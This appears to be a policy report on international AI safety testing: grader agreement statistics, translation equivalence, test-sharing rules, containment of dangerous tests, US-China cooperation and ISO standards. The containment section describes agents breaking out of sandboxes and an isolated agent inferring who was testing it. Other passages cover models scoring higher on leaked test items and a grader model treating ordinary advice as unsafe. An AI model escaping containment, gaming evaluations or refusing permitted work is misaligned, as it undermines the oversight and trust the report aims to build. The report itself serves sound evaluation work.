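Raw agreement between two graders can look impressive when most responses are easy. Suppose a person and a machine grade the same 100 responses:

| | Machine: acceptable | Machine: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Person: acceptable** | 85 | 5 |
| **Person: unacceptable** | 5 | 5 |

The two graders agree on 90 of the 100 responses. But each calls 90 acceptable, so they would often agree even if they assigned verdicts at random in the same proportions. Both would say "acceptable" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and "unacceptable" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so they would agree 82% of the time by chance.

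Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the graders achieve:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here the machine found only half of the responses that the person considered unacceptable. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha apply the same idea to more than two graders.

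Kappa also depends on the mix of responses. If each grader had called 50 of the 100 acceptable, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. Equally careful graders can therefore get different kappas in two studies with different mixes. When nearly every response gets the same label, a few disagreements can bring kappa close to zero.

A machine grader can also have a respectable kappa despite a dangerous pattern of mistakes. In the Japanese results from Vij and colleagues, people rejected 81 of one model's 400 responses, and the machine grader missed 40 of those. It raised no false alarms, so kappa was still about 0.62, which a common convention labels "substantial" agreement. A safety report should therefore give the full table of counts as well as kappa.

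### Machine graders in several languages

Recent studies disagree about how well machine graders work outside English, partly because they measure different things.

Some studies found little or no drop in agreement between human and machine graders outside English. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), kappa between a person and a machine grader was 0.66 in English, 0.63 in Korean and 0.65 in Chinese. Only one native speaker checked each language, on roughly 100 pairs of responses, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. All three languages are well represented online.

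*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) covered 12 South Asian languages, including Odia and Nepali. Eighteen bilingual annotators checked 3,000 responses, and their kappa with the machine grader averaged about 0.64. Agreement between annotators was 0.67, so the machine grader agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with each other.

Agreement between people is a useful benchmark for a machine grader, which can't reasonably be expected to agree with people much more than they agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) made the same comparison and found agreement of 0.71 between machine and person and 0.76 between two people, though each annotator labelled only 30 responses. In *BabelSafe* (2026), which covers 13 language settings, individual annotators matched the dataset's labels only 81.6% of the time overall and 72.6% on responses written to be borderline.

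Fu and Liu (2025) report the most pessimistic results in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* They gave five older models the same questions and answers in up to 25 languages and checked whether each model's verdicts stayed the same. The average Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only about 0.3. But every answer was correct, so a perfect grader would have given them all the same label, and kappa can be low when nearly all labels are the same, even if the verdicts mostly agree. On a reading test, GPT-3.5 marked 97.7% of the answers correct, yet its kappa was 0.14.

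The skewed labels only partly explain the low kappa. On mathematics, the graders wrongly rejected between 15% and 44% of the correct answers, and kappa stayed between 0.10 and 0.26. This suggests that the graders made different mistakes in different languages.

Fu and Liu also tried two remedies. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grades raised its kappa on the reading test from 0.25 to 0.32, although *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) notes that Fu and Liu tested prompts on only that grader. A majority vote of three open models scored 0.32 on the same test when the models gave yes-or-no verdicts. That was much better than the worst of the three, at 0.07, but slightly below the best, at 0.36.

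*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) found that 10–14% of verdicts flipped when the language changed, enough to reorder models with similar scores. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) cites earlier work in which machine graders gave more generous ratings in languages with less training data.

#### Six graders, six languages

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the Network's work. Canada's National Research Council carried it out for the country's AI safety institute, with a co-author from Singapore. Six machine graders assessed responses in English, French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. The responses were to 300 questions about either advice in areas such as finance or automated decisions such as hiring, and 56 questions about violence, crime and similar harms. The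 graders answered six yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it was safe.

These are some of the results for the safety question:

| Comparison | Raw agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Command-A with itself in six languages, advice | 98.7% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 with itself in six languages, violence | 97.4% | 0.79 |
| All six graders in English, advice | 73.8% | −0.04 |
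| All six graders in English, violence | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| All six graders in Telugu, violence | 90.3% | 0.42 |

The first two rows have almost the same raw agreement but very different alphas. Command-A gave nearly all the advice the same label, so its consistency shows little about whether it can recognise unsafe advice in any language.

The graders also applied different definitions of "safe". Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields, while the other graders were more permissive. They agreed much more on whether responses to the violence questions were refusals, with alphas of 0.89 to 0.93 in every language. A joint test could therefore ask graders narrow questions, such as whether the response contains usable steps, and apply the definition of "safe" afterwards.

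Grades also varied when Vishnubhotla and colleagues reworded the English advice, for example by making it more formal or more cautious. When grading whether a response explained itself, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an alpha of 0.80 across languages but only 0.24 across English rewordings. Some rewordings deliberately made the response less explicit, so a few changed grades may have been reasonable. Still, an institute that tests only translations could mistake a grader's sensitivity to style for an effect of language.

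The study has no human grades to show which verdicts were right, and Google Translate produced the translations without a thorough human check. The French and Farsi figures for agreement between graders on advice are identical on all six questions, which looks like a copying error.

#### What a second machine can't replace

A second machine grader costs little to run, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) compared three graders on responses from five countries. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5 agreed more with each other (kappa 0.84) than with the human annotator (0.59 and 0.69, respectively) on attempts to get round safeguards.

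Native speakers are therefore hard to replace, and researchers often leave them out where they would be most useful. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers on multilingual grading. In 23 of them, researchers checked the grader against human or reference labels in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. One team built a grader for five languages and compared it with human ratings only in English. Eight papers included no such check, and three of those involved grading responses in languages with little training data.

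### When a translated item is a different item

Even perfect graders can't make two scores comparable if the items differ. A translation can change an item in several ways:

- **Literal wording.** A correct translation can sound unnatural or change how harmful a request seems, as happened with the Malay prompt about handwriting in the Network's language exercise. Machine translation into Cantonese often slipped into Mandarin and needed heavy editing.
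- **Cultural references.** An English name in a Telugu sentence makes the prompt look foreign, and a local celebrity may mean nothing abroad. A model can then fail to recognise a privacy violation because it doesn't recognise the person.
- **Law.** The same request can be illegal in one country and harmless in another.
- **Norms of refusal.** Annotators in the Network's exercise found that responses in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a blunt "no", which would seem impolite. In Cantonese, models sometimes steered the user towards legal alternatives without openly refusing.

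Graders told to look for "I can't help with that" would undercount polite refusals. Asking them whether the response gave the harmful help is safer. Graders also need to know which country's norms to apply. Canada's reviewers judged the Cantonese responses by the laws and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that the machine grader did not account for regional context.

#### Comparing item by item

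Average scores can hide these problems. Suppose a model passes 80 of 100 items in English and 80 in French, but it passes 10 items only in English and another 10 only in French. The averages match, yet the language changed the result on 20 items.

Some of those changes would have happened anyway, because a model's answers vary from run to run. The laboratory should therefore also run the English test twice. If 8 items change between the two English runs, chance could explain a good part of the 20 changes, but not if only 1 item does.

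The choice of summary statistic matters when a test covers many languages. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that a prompt got the same safety label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time. This is a very strict measure. Even if each language independently had an 84% chance of getting a prompt's usual label, all 12 would get it only about 12% of the time. The figure also combines real differences in the models' responses with mistakes by the grader.

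Testing several models helps to distinguish a bad translation from a weak safeguard. If 10 of 12 models refuse an English request to forge handwriting but only 2 refuse the Malay version, and the same models do about equally well in both languages on the other items, the Malay item should probably be checked. Educational testers call this differential item functioning, meaning that people with similar overall ability have different chances of success on one item because of the group they belong to.

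This comparison assumes that most of the items are equivalent, so it can't detect whether the whole translation is slightly easier than the original. It also can't show why an item's results differ between languages. Every model might really be worse at spotting forgery requests in Malay. In that case, a laboratory that automatically deleted unusual items would delete its evidence of a safety gap.

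Native speakers should therefore decide whether an item is equivalent before they see the models' results. A thorough review could work like this:

1. One native speaker translates the item, aiming to preserve the intent and the level of harm.
2. A second native speaker, who hasn't seen the original, describes what the translated request asks for.
3. A third person compares that description with the original and keeps, corrects or replaces the item.
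4. For a sample of items, the laboratory tests two independent translations. If switching between two French versions changes the result as often as switching from English to French, wording may matter more than language.

Reviewing only a sample of a test's translations leaves errors in the rest uncorrected. In *IndicSafe*, native speakers translated the prompts, but reviewers still had to replace 28 of the 720 translations they checked. At that rate, about 200 of the 5,280 unchecked translations would also need replacing.

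Some items have no good translation. *XL-SafetyBench* uses items grounded in each country, which should be more realistic but makes scores hard to compare between countries. A joint test could have a common set of translated items for comparing languages and a local set for each country, scored separately.

### How much agreement is enough

No level of agreement seems to be accepted as enough for an AI safety test to count as internationally applicable. ISO 5725 provides a way to measure the spread between laboratories, but the acceptable spread depends on what the result is for. Labels for kappa values, such as "substantial", are conventions that don't reflect the harm a missed response could do. In its language exercise, the Network reported which languages had more than 5% disagreement between people and the machine grader, but it used 5% to present the results, not as a pass mark.

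How closely laboratories need to agree depends on the decision their results will inform. Suppose a government will order further tests if a model's true score is above 75. With a reproducibility standard deviation of 4.3, a single foreign result would have to be above about 82 to give 95% confidence that the true score is above 75. If the laboratories reduced the standard deviation to 1.5, a result of 77.5 would be enough. Even with the larger standard deviation, the test could be precise enough to make the decision for a model that scores 95, but not for one that scores 78.

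Before calling a method internationally applicable, its developers could reasonably be expected to show four things:

- **Laboratories.** Several independent laboratories, including some that didn't design the test, get results close enough to lead to the same decision.
- **Graders.** In each language, the machine grader agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, and it rarely misses harmful responses.
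- **Items.** Native speakers have reviewed every translated item, and the developers have explained any items that behave differently.
- **Scope.** The claim names the languages, types of harm and types of model that the developers tested.

The second condition requires a lot of human work. To be 95% confident that a grader misses fewer than 10% of harmful responses in one language, a laboratory must test it on at least 29 harmful examples and find no misses. If 10% of responses are harmful, people would have to read about 290 responses to find that many, and repeat the work for every language. Many methods will probably meet the conditions for English and a few other widely used languages long before they meet them for Telugu or Kiswahili. Until then, describing a method as "applicable in English, French and Japanese" is more accurate than calling it "international".

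## Deciding which tests and findings to share

Other laboratories can check a test only if they can see it. But published test questions can end up in models' training data, and some questions and answers could help people make weapons or break into computers. In February 2026, UK AISI listed what to share and what to withhold as one of the Network's open questions.

Canada's institute proposed an answer in July. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends openness by default, with "selective disclosure" for three kinds of material:

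- datasets with dangerous contents, such as detailed questions and answers about weapons or cyberattacks
- methods that get round a model's safeguards
- test items that could end up in the training data of later models

Evaluators would still publish the usual details of their methods and results, along with any conflicts of interest. If they withhold a dataset, they should explain how they built and validated it, perhaps with invented examples.

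The Canadian institute distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments and members of the Network, and the model's developer. In practice, some of an institute's own staff are often a fourth audience, because they may lack the security clearance to see the most dangerous material.

### Sharing a test in parts

Evaluators can publish some parts of a test and withhold others. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) compares this with the drug industry, where companies publish trial protocols and data on side effects but not how to make the drug. The table applies this idea to an AI test. Its last column is a starting point, and some tests may need tighter limits.

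| Part | What others can do with it | Main risk | Widest sensible audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Judge whether the score answers their own question | Almost none | Public |
| Method | Repeat and criticise the test | Some elicitation techniques also help attackers | Public, except for those techniques |
| Code | Run the same test and find bugs | It may contain items, answers or attack tools | Public, once evaluators have removed these |
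| Items | Check quality and translations | Models train on them, and some are dangerous | Public for a sample, partner institutes for most, cleared staff for weapons |
| Answers | Check the answer key | As for items, but often more dangerous | Partner institutes, or cleared staff for weapons |
| Logs | Find refusals, cheating and faults | They repeat the items and may contain harmful responses | Partner institutes, with extracts for the developer |
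| Scores | Make a decision | A high score may show attackers which model to use | Usually the public |
| Weaknesses found | Fix the model | Attackers may use them before the fix | Developer and partner institutes, with an outline for the public later |

The developer needs details of a weakness to fix it, but could also train its next model on the test items. An institute can therefore send complete logs for a few failures and then retire those items.

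Developers also share confidential information with evaluators. According to UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British and American institutes non-public tools and details of their safeguards. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says that a high-level list of safeguards gives evaluators a general picture, while filter thresholds and classifier weights let them look for specific faults but would help attackers much more if they leaked. An institute that receives such details in confidence probably can't pass them on, so its partner would need its own agreement with the developer.

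Institutes may also share more with some partners than with others, as Britain and Canada do when they use Five Eyes channels. Thurnherr (2025) argued in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that the two institutes should share some categories of information with the Network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out four levels of public disclosure: nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. Publishing nothing carries the least risk of a leak, but outsiders can't tell whether the developer fixed any problems. Allowing this option also makes it easy to publish only the flattering results. Partners could reasonably agree to announce every test they complete, even if some of the results stay secret.

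### Checking a test that stays secret

The Canadian institute wants evaluators to withhold a large share of their test items, because developers can use published ones to generate similar training data. It does not specify the exact share. Evaluators can also use the private items to check the public ones.

Suppose an institute publishes 60 test items and keeps 240 of similar difficulty private. A later model passes 95% of the public items and 80% of the private ones. The standard error of that 15-point gap is √(0.95 × 0.05/60 + 0.80 × 0.20/240), or about 3.8 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The model has probably trained on the public items or close imitations of them. With only 20 items in each set, the standard error would be about 10 points, and chance could plausibly explain the gap.

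Private test items can leak during the test itself. If the model runs on its developer's computers, the developer receives every item that the evaluator sends. A contract can forbid the developer to keep the items, but the evaluator may struggle to check whether it has. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities from a conference with participants from 11 countries, recommends a double-blind set-up. The evaluator can't directly access the model's parameters, and the developer can't see exactly which tests the evaluator runs. According to the paper, secure methods are possible, but much of the engineering remains to be done.

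A partner that can't see the items still needs some reason to trust them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) suggests cryptographic commitments, which work roughly like this:

1. Before the test, the institute adds a secret random string to the file of items and runs it through a hash function, a program that turns any file into a short code.
2. It publishes the code but keeps the file.
3. If it later releases the file, anyone can run the same program and compare the codes. A different code means that the file has changed.

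This shows that nobody swapped the items after seeing the results, but somebody still has to read the items to judge whether they were any good. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that a small confidential panel should examine material that researchers can't publish. If even a panel can't see the material, the researchers' paper would carry a label limiting its claims. Two governments could use the same arrangement, with experts from a third country on the panel.

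Evaluators can also put a canary string, a unique piece of text, in a published dataset. If a model can reproduce the string, its training data probably included the dataset. A model that can't reproduce it may still have been trained on a copy without the string.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* allows researchers to record what they are withholding and why, then release it when the risk has fallen. This suits most test items, which soon become too easy for newer models, but is much less suitable for biology, because a dangerous laboratory method stays dangerous even as models improve.

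### A language test, a cyber test and a biology test

Suppose the British and Canadian institutes run three tests together. They would need a different sharing plan for each.

The language test has 300 harmful requests, each in English and French, and measures how often a model refuses them. Most of the requests aren't dangerous to publish, since a request like "help me break into my employer's network" doesn't explain how to do it. The bigger risk of publishing them is that a developer could train its model to refuse those exact sentences. The institutes could publish 60 of the pairs, along with the rubric, the settings and the score for each language. Both institutes need all 300 pairs, because native speakers have to check every translation. The institutes should keep any harmful responses private and report successful jailbreaks to the developer.

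The cyber test has 40 challenges on a simulated company network. The institutes could publish the skills tested, the difficulty ratings, the number of attempts, the status of the safeguards and the score with its margin of error, along with one or two retired challenges. The US government has published less than this about its own framework. The partner laboratory needs the whole simulated network, the solutions and the logs to repeat the test.

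If a challenge uses an unfixed flaw in real software, the institutes should restrict the challenge to cleared staff and warn the software's maker before telling anyone else.

The biology test has 100 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. The institutes could publish its broad subject, how experts wrote and checked the questions, the human baseline, and whether the model scored above or below that baseline. This would be more than UK AISI released about its biology tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but would give an attacker little practical help. The developer should get the overall result and details of any safeguard failures, but not the full set of questions.

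Only cleared biologists would read the questions and answers, in a secure room. If the Canadian side saw only a random sample of 20 of the 100 questions and found no faults, up to about a dozen of the 100 could still be faulty, at 95% confidence. It would be better for at least one Canadian expert to read them all.

A detailed description of a biological AI tool may also reveal more than it used to. In October 2026, UK AISI reported on tests of whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, keeping a tool private offers little protection when a full description of how it works is published.

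### Containing a dangerous test

The institute that hosts a dangerous test is responsible for keeping the model and the test material under control. In July 2026, Britain's institute stopped a group of cyber tests after a security incident, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). A partner could ask a host for safeguards such as these:

- **Network limits.** The test computers can reach only the addresses that the task needs. UK AISI now expects evaluators to justify internet access instead of allowing it by default.
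- **Live monitoring.** Software watches the test as it runs and can block actions outside its scope. A named person is always available to stop it.
- **Checked tasks.** The host confirms that the intended solution works, and tells the agent what it must not touch.
- **Restricted access.** Only named staff can open the items or use a version of the model with its safeguards off, and the system records what they do.
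- **Outside review.** Independent experts examine the containment before the partner sends any sensitive material.
- **Notice and deletion.** The host reports any breach within an agreed number of hours, and deletes the partner's material on an agreed date.

Evaluators can also test containment directly. In March 2026, UK AISI released SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of a common kind of isolated environment. A month later it described an experiment in which an isolated agent identified the institute by name and pieced together part of its research history. Hosts should therefore remove names, old files and other clues from the test environment.

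Strict containment can make a hacking test less realistic. It also takes money and specialist staff, so a country like Kenya could find it even harder to run tests that it helped to write. If a better-equipped institute hosts the test instead, Kenyan staff should at least be able to watch the run and read the logs.

### What rival countries can research together

These arrangements assume that the partners broadly trust each other. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked at what countries could do together without that trust. They identify four ways in which joint safety research could backfire:

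- It could make AI more capable everywhere, because some safety methods also improve performance.
- It could help the rival catch up.
- It could reveal other secrets, such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure.
- It could give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then compare four areas of research:

| Area | Example | Main risks | Difficulty of cooperation |
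|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a developer used for training | Inspectors learn about chips or security systems; hidden backdoors | Lower |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Countries shape the rules to suit themselves | Lower |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers or testing software | A rival misuses the computers or tampers with the software | Higher |
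| Evaluations | Joint tests of hacking ability | Sharing elicitation techniques, national secrets or access to models | Higher |

The argument for sharing protocols is that writing down what both sides already know reveals very little. This is convincing for rules on counting attempts or reporting a margin of error. It is weaker for a complete evaluation protocol, which includes prompts and elicitation methods, because methods that improve test results can also make a model more useful in practice. Bucknall and colleagues themselves point out that telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and that some developers then built the instruction into their systems.

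Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could still cooperate on evaluations of less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased content. Such tests reveal few military secrets, but they seem a poor place for the United States and China to start, because the two governments disagree about which political content is harmful.

*The Singapore Consensus* takes a similar view. Song and colleagues describe "areas of mutual interest" in which competitors benefit from sharing, much as Boeing and Airbus work together on aviation safety. Their examples include some verification methods, risk management standards, risk thresholds and some risk evaluations. For instance, a country that discovers that a new system could help criminals everywhere may want to warn its rivals. But Song and colleagues caution that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be too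 sensitive to share.

The Singapore document adds political weight more than independent evidence. Its planning committee included American scientists and scientists from Tsinghua University in Beijing, and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Shanghai AI Laboratory contributed as individuals. But it cites Bucknall and colleagues on this point, and several people, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, worked on both documents.

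### American and Chinese talks in 2026

The US and Chinese governments agreed at a Beijing summit in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). By September relations were tense, and three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Chinese officials had reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026).

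The dispute matters for joint testing because test logs consist largely of a model's outputs. An American developer may refuse to let a Chinese laboratory keep the logs, even though a few thousand responses are probably of little use compared with what a company could collect through ordinary access to the model.

The talks continued despite the accusations, and later that month the governments were discussing an alert system for AI incidents (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). President Xi's visit to Washington ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that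 the American one calls the subject "super intelligence".

The clearest reference to testing came on 10 November, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that President Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep American leadership. Best practices fit the "protocols" that Bucknall and colleagues consider easier to cooperate on, and neither country would have to hand over a model or a secret test to exchange them.

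There seems to be no published test from 2026 that American and Chinese government evaluators ran together. The British and American institutes tested China's Kimi K3 without a Chinese partner.

Unofficial cooperation goes further, though mostly on policy. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the World Internet Conference's November 2025 report on global AI governance, with contributions from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and several European universities. The report shows that Chinese companies and Western academics can write recommendations together, though this is much easier than agreeing on a test score.

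Competing companies find joint testing difficult even within one country. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models.

### Whether to include China in shared standards

The best reason to include China is that its models are widely available and close to the frontier. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models with downloadable weights, performed about as well on cyber tests as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. If Chinese developers use different tests, other governments will find it harder to compare models that their citizens can download with models from elsewhere. China also takes part in SC 42, so an ISO testing standard is more likely to succeed if Chinese experts helped write it.

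There is also a more self-interested argument for safety talks, which is that they give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses, according to former US officials who spoke to Chow. Chinese officials presumably learn something about the United States as well, which critics of cooperation would consider a drawback.

One reason not to share a test is that it could help a rival. A shared test of hacking ability would give both countries a way to measure progress towards better cyberweapons. Countries can also use standards to favour their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues consider such misuse the exception, but they describe Chinese organisations promoting standards at the International Telecommunication Union that China could then enforce on foreign companies. And if a Chinese or American laboratory reports a result for a model that only it can access, officials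 in the other country have little way to check it.

These objections are strong for dangerous test items, elicitation techniques and access to closed models. They are much weaker for rules on measurement and reporting, many of which the Network has already published. It therefore makes sense to include China in those standards, while smaller groups of countries keep control of the dangerous tests.

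A modest first project could avoid most secrecy concerns. An American and a Chinese laboratory could each choose one model with downloadable weights and test both models on the same public mathematics questions, in English and Mandarin. Each laboratory could then use the other's logs to repeat its tests. The project would not measure the models' abilities in weapons development or hacking, but the laboratories would learn whether they can reproduce each other's scores, and could fix their methods if they can't.

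## Turning a joint method into a recognised standard

A joint method becomes a recognised standard when countries that had no part in writing it rely on its results. The method has to win a vote at ISO, and somebody has to require the test, check the laboratories that run it and persuade other governments to accept their reports. ISO/IEC 42119-8, Singapore's proposed standard for testing text systems, is the best public example of a method taking this route, although in mid-2026 it was still near the start of the formal process.

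### The route step by step

Suppose the British and Canadian institutes' test of refusals in English and French has worked well, and they want other countries to accept it. They would probably go through these steps:

1. They collect evidence that the method works, including how far apart the two laboratories' scores were and how often the machine grader missed a harmful answer in each language.
2. They publish a specification with a version number. ISO usually sells its standards, so the institutes should release the code and sample items separately under an open licence.
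3. Outside laboratories run the test using only the specification. If a laboratory in Senegal has to phone London to ask what counts as a refusal, the specification needs another draft.
4. A national standards body, such as BSI or the Standards Council of Canada, proposes the work to SC 42. Some international organisations with liaison status can also make proposals, but a national testing institute can't do so directly.
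5. Experts from other countries comment on the committee's drafts and rewrite them. From this point the institutes no longer control the text.
6. ISO and IEC publish the standard.
7. A law, a regulator or a public buyer requires companies to use it.
8. Accreditation bodies check that laboratories can run the test competently, normally against ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories.
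9. Governments agree to accept reports from each other's accredited laboratories.

The third step is easy to skip because ISO's rules don't require a committee to rerun a test before voting on it. Committee members mostly comment on wording. They could have read the Network's pilot protocol closely without noticing that Singapore's software was extracting answers incorrectly. The error was discovered only because three institutes had run the same test.

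*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that testing institutes are well placed to help with the fourth step because they combine technical expertise with a government mandate to work internationally. It compares three groups of countries: the signatories of the Seoul Declaration on AI safety, those signatories plus China, and a globally inclusive group. The first would probably agree fastest, but it would leave out China.

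The seventh step is difficult in Europe because following part 8 wouldn't by itself give a company the presumption of compliance. CEN and CENELEC would first have to turn part 8 into a European standard, and the Commission would have to extend its request beyond high-risk systems to cover most chatbots.

Public buyers can move much faster. A health ministry could require part 8 in its contract for a chatbot on the day ISO and IEC publish it. RAND describes a similar option for AI security standards, in which a government programme authorises developers for federal use. The other options RAND describes include a regime that the government enforces on high-risk developers and an industry consortium that certifies companies. Procurement seems the easiest place to start, although it can't compel a developer that doesn't want to sell to the government.

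### Where part 8 came from

Part 8 builds on three Singaporean projects, according to the trade publication SmartCitiesWorld: the AI Verify toolkit, a starter kit for testing applications based on language models, and the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. This influence is documented only in general terms, and nobody has published a list of which parts of the toolkit went into the draft.

The link to the Network's joint tests is weaker. The proposal text in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8 Artificial intelligence* cites the exercises of November 2024 and February 2025 only as examples of current practice. It also mentions Japan's red teaming guide and two open-source tools, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect. This shows awareness of the joint tests, but not that any of their results became a requirement.

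Singapore helped to lead both exercises, so some influence on the standard's content is still likely. If the finished standard requires people to check machine graders separately in each language, the February 2025 exercise would be an obvious source. Part 8 has no documented link to the July 2025 agent exercise and doesn't cover agents.

The public record gives only a rough idea of how long each stage took:

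| Stage | Date | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| First joint test | October–November 2024 | Up to two months |
| Second joint test | Results in February 2025 | Not public |
| Writing the proposal | After the second test, probably by mid-2025 | Not public |
| Vote on the proposal | Before June 2026 | Normally three months |
| Registration as a project | By June 2026 | At most 16 months after the second test's results |
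| Publication | Mid-2028 or mid-2029, if registration was in June 2026 | Two years on ISO's accelerated track, three by default |

The mid-2025 date is an inference from the proposal's use of part 3's old number, ISO/IEC 17847, which suggests that the proposal predates the end of the renumbering. SC 42 discussed part 8 at its April 2026 meeting in Singapore, which was due to include more than 250 experts from over 35 national bodies, including those of the United States and China. According to ISO/IEC, a working group had prepared a draft by June.

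The publication dates may be optimistic. Part 8 is meant to rely on part 7 and ISO/IEC 23282, which were still unfinished in the summer of 2026. If either is late, the committee will have to wait or write its own version of the missing rules.

### Two systems in which countries accept each other's results

A company that wants to sell a new pesticide in Japan and Germany doesn't have to repeat its fish toxicity tests for each country. In 1981 the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, agreed to the Mutual Acceptance of Data. Under this agreement, German officials have to accept a Japanese laboratory's data if the laboratory followed the OECD's fish toxicity guideline and Principles of Good Laboratory Practice. The principles require, among other things, a written study plan, a named study director and an archive of the raw data.

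Governments inspect the laboratories, and foreign inspectors evaluate each country's inspection programme. Several countries outside the OECD have joined, including Singapore, India and South Africa. The OECD estimated in 2019 that the system saves governments and companies more than €309 million a year.

German officials have to accept the data, but they can still ban the pesticide. Keeping the data separate from the decision is probably the system's most useful feature for AI, because governments disagree much more about acceptable risk than about how to record a test. The tests can also change without ending the duty to accept data. In 2002 the OECD deleted its original guideline on the toxicity of swallowed chemicals, after adopting alternatives that use fewer animals.

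In October 1999, the directors of national measurement institutes from 38 countries signed a mutual recognition arrangement. These institutes maintain each country's reference standards for quantities such as mass and voltage. Because the arrangement isn't a treaty, parliaments didn't have to ratify it.

The arrangement relies on key comparisons. Several institutes measure the same object, often shipping it from one to the next, and each reports a value and its uncertainty. The organisers calculate a reference value and publish how far each institute's result was from it. Foreign experts also review what each institute claims it can measure, and an open database lists the approved claims.

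The same calculation could work for an AI test. Suppose a comparison gives a reference score of 82 ± 1, and a laboratory whose result didn't contribute to that reference reports 79 ± 3. The difference is 3 points, with an uncertainty of √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2 points, so the two scores are consistent. If the laboratory had claimed ±1, the uncertainty of the difference would be only 1.4 points, and a 3-point difference would suggest that the laboratory had missed a source of error.

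AI testing lacks most of the conditions that these systems depend on:

| Condition | Chemical safety | National measurement | AI safety testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can test the same thing | Samples of the same chemical | A shared object | Mainly for models with downloadable weights |
| Agreed methods | OECD Test Guidelines | Common units and comparison protocols | General guidance, but no formal standard test for dangerous capabilities |
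| Checks on laboratories | Government inspections | Key comparisons and expert review | Occasional joint exercises |
| A commitment to accept results | Binding on OECD members | Signed by the institutes | No general agreement |
| Freedom to make different decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The lack of agreed methods is the most serious gap. Two laboratories will normally agree on whether a fish died during a test, but they may disagree on whether a chatbot's financial advice is unsafe.

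The measurement arrangement is the easier one to copy. The Network's institutes could choose a model with downloadable weights, save an exact copy and run a small comparison on it every year. They could start with questions that have clear answers and move on to testing refusals once their scores agree. The OECD's history suggests that the institutes don't need every safeguard at the start. Its members agreed to accept each other's data in 1981 and adopted their decision on monitoring laboratories in 1989.

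### How a standard can go wrong

#### The committee fixes the method too early

*Don't expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'* (Hersey, 2025) reports that in March 2025 the director of the UK's AI Security Institute warned against expecting mature standards for current AI applications while developers were looking ahead to far more disruptive technology. If a committee had turned the Network's 2024 pilot straight into a standard, for example, it might have fixed a limit on response length that suited Llama 3.1. Many newer models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so the limit could have cut them off and made them look less capable than they were.

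Standardising the most stable parts first would be safer. Laboratories will need to record the model version, the settings and the number of attempts however models change. Rules for checking a grader against human judgements should also last a while. Prompts and numerical settings should come last, if they belong in a formal standard at all.

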